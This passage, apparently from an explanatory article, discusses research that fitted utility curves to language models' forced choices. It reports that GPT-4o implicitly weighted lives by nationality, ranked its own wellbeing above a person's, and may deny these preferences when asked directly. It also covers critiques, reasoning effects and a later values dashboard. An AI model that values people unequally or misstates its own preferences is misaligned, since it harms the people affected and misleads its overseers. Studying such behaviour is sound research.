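for every country. An exchange rate is the ratio of the two numbers at which the curves of two countries give the same utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States, although the researchers note that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. In a similar test with years of healthy life, it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

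Taken at face value, these exchange rates violate impartiality, but they depend heavily on a, which measures how much the number of people matters to the choice. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. With a difference of 0.46, the rate is about 1.6 when a is 1 and about 10 when a is 0.2. A slight preference between countries can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate in a model whose choices depend little on the number of people.

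The curve is not utilitarian even within a single country, because going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. A model that maximised expected utility on this curve would rank saving 10 people for certain equally with an even chance of saving 1 or 100, although the gamble saves 50.5 on average. The curve may partly result from the fitting, since its scale comes from how consistently the model chooses.

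### Rewording the question

Critics have questioned whether the models were trading some lives against others at all. The prompt asked which of two implied states of the world the model would prefer. That is closer to asking which piece of news is better than to asking whom to save. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had much weaker preferences between nationalities when the wording made clear that the people would otherwise die. GPT-4o consistently treated lives from different countries as equal when it could choose a neutral option.

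Mazeika and colleagues did check other changes of wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered punctuation and labels, and placed the questions inside long software logs. The fitted utilities remained strongly correlated, so the results are unlikely to be noise. But two sets of utilities can correlate strongly even if they rank the countries differently, because both put saving a child far above receiving a coffee mug. Mazeika and colleagues also deliberately kept the meaning of the questions the same, whereas the critics changed it.

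Reasoning before answering may matter more. *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, an online discussion of later tests, quotes Mazeika as saying that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason first. One participant concluded that the whole effect disappears in reasoning models, but this goes further than Mazeika did, since a rate much closer to 1 may still be unequal. Mazeika's remark does suggest that the original figures reflect quick judgments, and that a model that thinks before acting might act differently.

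The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a related method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Its questions about countries cover which country the model trusts more to be a force for good and whose growing influence it would welcome. A model could rank countries clearly on these questions and still value every citizen's life equally, so the dashboard does not replicate the result about lives. It also turns off the models' extended thinking and excludes refusals from the scores. If a model declined to rank two countries in nine of ten replies, only the remaining reply would count toward its score.

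### What the choices are evidence of

The forced choices are good evidence that a language model can consistently favour some groups of people over others in some kinds of question, whatever it says when asked directly. They are weaker evidence of how the model would act. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time.

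The exchange rates also don't show how much weight anyone had in RLHF. GPT-4o's later choices don't imply that an American annotator's comparisons counted for a tenth as much as a Japanese annotator's. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a reward model with the language model's own values, and they suspect that different models have such similar utilities because of the text they learn from before RLHF. A company could give every annotator equal weight and still produce a biased model if the annotators shared a prejudice or never saw an answer that revealed one.

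Mazeika and colleagues also simulated an assembly of citizens using census data and trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to imitate the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on test questions. Whether such a model treats people impartially depends on what the assembly prefers.

Even an exchange rate of exactly 1 between every pair of countries would show only that a model was impartial between them, and a model that followed maximin could be impartial too.
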